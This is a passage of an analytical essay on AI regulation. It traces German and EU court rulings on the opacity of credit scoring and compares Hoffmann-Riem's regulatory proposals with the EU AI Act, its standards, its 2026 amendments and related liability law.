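Three judgments on credit scoring show how opacity works in practice and how far courts can reduce it. The first, from January 2014, concerned Schufa, Germany's leading credit agency. A woman's car loan had initially fallen through because Schufa supplied incorrect information about her, according to the state data protection authority Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg (2014). She sued to learn how Schufa had calculated her score. The Federal Court of Justice held that she could find out which data about her had gone into the score, but not how Schufa weighted them or which groups it compared her with.

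The court regarded the method as a trade secret. According to the banking trade publisher Kreditwesen, the court reasoned that a scoring method is worth protecting if its predictions make it commercially valuable, and that competitors could copy it once its details became known. A Bundestag paper later complained that credit agencies gave people only summarised data, which meant little without further information, and that they relied on the judgment to keep the rest secret. Hoffmann-Riem cites the judgment as his example of a trade secret that blocks transparency.

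The dispute behind *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the first of two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), also involved Schufa. A lender refused a woman a loan after Schufa gave it negative information about her. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the individual factors or their weighting. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

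That last argument mattered because the GDPR gives people special rights against decisions "based solely on automated processing", including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank made a decision, Schufa would not owe her this information, and the bank could not supply it because it did not have it. The Court of Justice rejected this result, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

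The ruling deals with opacity caused by dividing work between companies. Schufa had the knowledge but the lender had the duty to explain, and the court moved that duty to Schufa. It did not decide how much Schufa had to explain. A lender may still be able to avoid the ruling by arguing that the score was only one factor among several.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) goes further. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling, and she had to sue again.

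The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. She might learn, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

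If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

A trade secret is therefore less of a barrier than it was when Hoffmann-Riem wrote. A company can still keep its formula from customers and competitors, but not from everyone who might check it. The arrangement resembles Wischmeyer's division of work, in which the individual gets a short explanation and an authority gets the details. But the court combined it with an individual right, about which Wischmeyer had been sceptical. The two are more compatible than his scepticism suggests, because the right is modest and does not require the company to disclose the whole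 system.

The Austrian case also shows why the individual right needs an authority to support it. The customer noticed the problem only because the explanation plainly contradicted the refusal. A false but plausible explanation would probably have satisfied her. The dispute concerned a contract worth €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in her favour and the ruling from Luxembourg. Few people would persist that long, which supports Hoffmann-Riem's view that society cannot leave control of such systems to individual lawsuits.

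The balancing does not always favour disclosure either. In a decision reproduced in the Bavarian state's legal database, a court dismissed a claim over credit scoring and held that the company could withhold the parameters and weightings as trade secrets (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The case had reached the appeal court in Nuremberg by June 2025.

### How much explanation is enough

Hoffmann-Riem admits that his tools are mainly procedural. They do not supply the criteria for judging whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. He says those criteria should come from constitutional and transnational law and respect ethical principles. The gap is most noticeable with transparency, which he wants to be "sufficient" without defining the word. For example, a credit agency could assess the impact of its scoring system, have it certified and log every score without knowing what to tell a customer.

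The Court of Justice found a usable test by asking what the explanation is for. A customer has a right to contest an automated decision, so she must learn enough to contest it. The same approach would work for the other purposes Hoffmann-Riem names. Someone claiming damages needs enough to show that a defect caused the harm, and an authority looking for discrimination needs results for whole groups of applicants. An explanation that is enough for one person may be useless to another. Telling a customer that a longer stay at her address would have helped does not show whether the system disadvantages immigrants, who have often moved recently.

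Making an explanation clearer can also make it less accurate. If hundreds of factors contribute to a score, a three-sentence explanation has to leave most of them out, and a company can choose to mention only the most innocent ones. A regulator could require that explanations correctly predict what the system would do in similar cases, and test them against the system itself. That would make "sufficient" measurable, but someone would still have to decide how many wrong predictions to accept, and a tolerable error rate for film recommendations would be too high for loans.

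All this progress has come through data protection law, so the right in the Austrian case covers only personal data and automated decisions about individuals. Hoffmann-Riem does not say how much information should be available to people harmed in other ways, such as by a market crash, or to the authorities investigating such harm.

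## How the argument compares with EU regulation of AI

Schufa and Dun & Bradstreet Austria are both based in the EU, which makes it comparatively easy to enforce a judgment against them. Many other companies provide AI services to European users from other continents. Hoffmann-Riem counts this among the obstacles to effective law, because digital services, their infrastructure and their business models usually cross national borders. The large IT companies want to operate the same way everywhere, so they treat differing national rules as a hindrance and look for ways around them.

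### Borders, concentrated power and lenient states

Hoffmann-Riem concludes that a legislature can still bind a global company for the business it does on the legislature's territory, and he cites Article 3 of the GDPR as proof. He quotes its first paragraph, which applies the regulation to data processing connected with an establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The second paragraph would have supported his point better, because it covers companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output of their systems in the EU. An American firm that ranks job applicants for a French employer could therefore fall under the Act even if its software runs entirely in the United States.

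A company can still weaken the law's effect on it by choosing where to have its seat or by moving activities to another part of the group. Hoffmann-Riem gives the example of Google, whose terms of use in early 2019 applied Irish law wherever the GDPR allowed a choice. He calls Irish law notoriously weak but offers no evidence. Under the GDPR, a company's seat also determines which national authority leads an investigation, and several of the largest American companies have their European seat in Ireland.

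EU law has a partial remedy. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, instructed the Irish authority to fine Meta, and the fine came to €1.2 billion. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. For most other AI systems, each member state supervises its own market, so a company cannot avoid the other authorities by choosing where to base itself.

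The power of a few companies is a separate obstacle, which Hoffmann-Riem mentions only briefly. He sees two limits to competition law. There is no global competition law for the IT sector, and competition law is meant to keep markets working, so it does not automatically protect people against manipulation, discrimination or intrusions into their personality.

The second limit has proved less firm than Hoffmann-Riem suggested. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited parts of Facebook's terms of use. It reasoned that users could not freely consent to the company's data collection when they had no equivalent service to use instead. The Federal Court of Justice had no serious doubt that Facebook was dominant and had abused its position, and it cited the users' right to informational self-determination. Hoffmann-Riem welcomed the authority's approach in his 2022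 book. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 then imposed a similar consent rule on the largest platforms.

Hoffmann-Riem argues that national law is often not enough and calls for transnational and, where possible, global agreements. He wants states to work them out with companies, non-governmental organisations and other representatives of civil society. He expects such agreements to have lasting effects only if they rest on law that states make or share responsibility for, and if that law includes means of enforcement. EU law meets both conditions within the member states, so the AI Act is the obvious text to compare with his proposals.

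### Parallels with the AI Act

The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, about three months after Wischmeyer and Rademacher's e-book came out, and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU published the final text in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Hoffmann-Riem was therefore not responding to any of these texts. The resemblances in the table also do not show that he influenced them. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she became president of the Commission, and her officials could find most of the same tools in the GDPR and in product safety law.

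| Hoffmann-Riem's proposal | Counterpart in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bans or restrictions on some uses | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | The Act has a definite list |
| Certification, compulsory in risky areas | Conformity assessment (Article 43), supported by harmonised standards (Article 40) | Many providers assess their own systems |
| Records of software, changes and use | Technical documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Only for high-risk systems |
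| Impact assessment in almost every field | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Mainly for public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and some insurers |
| Continuous monitoring | Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider monitors its own product |
| Sufficient transparency | Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Only for decisions that use certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person |
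| A specialised digital agency | The AI Office | Part of the Commission, with a focus on general-purpose models |
| Regulated self-regulation | Code of practice for general-purpose models (Article 56) | Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are not |

The EU's list of prohibitions is more concrete than anything in Hoffmann-Riem's article. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine, including harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and social scoring. Hoffmann-Riem thought it extremely unlikely that anyone in western Europe would imitate the Chinese social credit system, but the EU still banned social scoring. The 2021 proposal covered only scoring by or for public authorities, but the final ban also covers private companies.

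The code of practice is the closest match to his ideas about self-regulation. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to comply and show this in some other way.

The Act has no real counterpart to innovation forcing, which sets deadlines for targets that nobody can yet meet. It promotes innovation mainly through regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new systems under an authority's supervision but set no targets for them to reach.

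The chapter seems to have drawn little published criticism. Brigante (2021), reviewing the whole book in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, describes the chapter in one paragraph and mentions hybrid regulation as one of its suggested solutions. Both of the book's editors contributed to Hoffmann-Riem, Kuschel and colleagues (2020), *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, which collects papers from a workshop for Hoffmann-Riem's 80th birthday. That volume continues his themes by discussing how the law's ideas of responsibility and justification can adapt to AI, but it does not reply to the chapter.

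### Risky products and effects on society

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans the most dangerous uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires some openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because it serves a purpose listed in an annex, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring borrowers.

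Much of the EU's method for regulating high-risk AI systems comes from its product safety law. The provider identifies the risks, tests the product, documents the results, declares that the product conforms to the rules and then puts it on the market. This works well when the danger comes from the individual product. Hoffmann-Riem instead starts from effects at three levels: output, impact and outcome. Outcomes are hard to detect by examining one product at a time.

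Suppose most large employers in a region buy the same recruitment program. The program may be accurate and treat men and women alike, so every employer can use it lawfully. But if it gives low scores to people who have changed jobs often, the same applicants will be rejected almost everywhere, and some may be shut out of the local labour market. An assessment of the program might not reveal this, because the harm depends on how many employers use it.

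The Act comes closest to addressing outcome in its rules on *systemic risk*, which covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

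That wording is broad enough to include much of what Hoffmann-Riem has in mind, but it covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The code of practice narrows the focus further by listing four risks that signatories must always examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation of public opinion is close to his concerns. His other examples, such as Airbnb's effect on rents, Amazon's on town centres and robots' on working conditions, mostly fall outside these rules.

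Other EU laws cover part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate. Since 2018, financial market law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls. Since May 2026, a regulation on short-term lets has required platforms to pass booking data to public authorities, so that a city can at least see how many homes have become holiday flats. These laws are consistent with Hoffmann-Riem's view that general rules need field-specific ones beside them, since a single AI statute would be poorly suited to settling housing policy. But in fields where no special law exists, nobody has a general duty to look for the slow social effects of AI.

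### His view of the 2021 proposal

In the 2022 book, Hoffmann-Riem insists that the law must recognise the importance of impact and outcome, and that lawyers must clarify how far it needs special provisions for them. He uses the Commission's proposal for the AI Act mainly to illustrate the problems of AI and some possible solutions. He does not assess the proposal against this demand, and he says that a critical analysis would have to be very detailed and is beyond the book's scope. In the preface, dated November 2021, he calls the EU's pending proposals on digital technology still insufficient, without singling out the AI Act.

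Hoffmann-Riem accepts in principle the Commission's reliance on established fields, including product liability law, consumer protection and the law on surveillance, provided that the rules also cover new forms of AI and allow effective control and sanctions. But he doubts that product liability law, which developed mainly for physical goods, transfers easily to intangible ones. He also notes that the proposal had no special rules for risky AI research. The final Act likewise exempts systems and models developed only for scientific research.

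He takes other objections from the proposal's critics. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius found many of its terms vague and complained that it would stop member states from passing stricter laws. Overall, they concluded that it would do more to deregulate AI than to restrain it. Andreas Ebert and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann thought the proposal gave too much weight to business interests, partly because companies could assess their own systems without outside control. They also objected that it lacked rights for the people whom AI evaluates and rules to help victims prove their case.

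The final Act addresses some of this. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, and those affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation. The proposal had treated private companies' use of emotion recognition leniently. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere. However, providers of most systems listed in the annex can still carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

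Hoffmann-Riem predicted that the Commission's proposal would not pass quickly or unchanged, and that rapid progress in AI might soon make it inadequate. Both predictions were right. Adoption took three years, and the Council and the Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered.

### Who writes the standards

The Act often states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards supply the details, and the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. A provider does not have to follow these standards, but if it does, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. This gives providers a strong incentive to use the standards, which gives the bodies that write them considerable power.

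Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that these bodies would do much of the real rule-making. They are private associations in which industry has most of the experts and money, and they have little experience with fundamental rights. Defenders of the system, including the Commission, reply that legislatures lack the technical knowledge and cannot rewrite a statute whenever the technology changes. The EU has regulated machinery and toys this way for decades. They can also point to public controls. The presumption arises only if the Commission chooses to publish a standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the Commission can write its own specifications if standards are missing or neglect fundamental rights. Consumer groups and trade unions may take part in the work. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an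 overriding public interest in access to them.

The arrangement fits Hoffmann-Riem's categories well, since he does not object to private standards with legal effects as long as the state remains responsible for the result. The difficulty is deciding which questions are technical. Engineers are the right people to define the format of a log file. But a standard that limited how much more often a recruitment program may wrongly reject women than men would involve a decision about equality, and the reasons for leaving log files to engineers would not apply to that decision.

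The standards have also been late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It presents the code of practice as a comparable tool, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

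### The law in December 2026

The EU amended the Act partly because the standards were missing. The Council gave final approval to the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force in July. It postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also added the ninth prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

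Other parts of the Act already apply, including the first eight prohibitions (since February 2025) and the rules on general-purpose models (since August 2025). The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now also fine providers of general-purpose models. But most of the tools in the table belong to the high-risk rules, so an applicant rejected by a recruitment program today still has to rely on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

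Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. Her complaint is the opposite of Hoffmann-Riem's, since she thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay supports Hoffmann-Riem's point that a rule needs procedures, staff and expertise behind it. It is also nearly the reverse of innovation forcing, because the missed deadlines gave companies more time instead of making them give up a technology.

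In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims who had to prove a company's fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

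The Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains in force. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which partly addresses Hoffmann-Riem's concern about intangible goods. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises because a system kept learning after it was sold. Courts can order the disclosure of evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be justified.

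These rules should help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but they will not help a customer denied a loan because of faulty scoring software. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial harm. The withdrawn proposal could have helped with such claims. The customer now depends on the GDPR, which provides for damages, and on national law.

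The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest thing outside the EU to the transnational law that Hoffmann-Riem wants. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and they can either apply its obligations to private companies or address the risks from those companies in other ways. A conference of the parties reviews its implementation, but no court can fine a company under it.

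In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call is not binding. If governments agree on a framework, Hoffmann-Riem's condition will apply to it too, and they will have to decide which authority can act against a company that ignores the framework.
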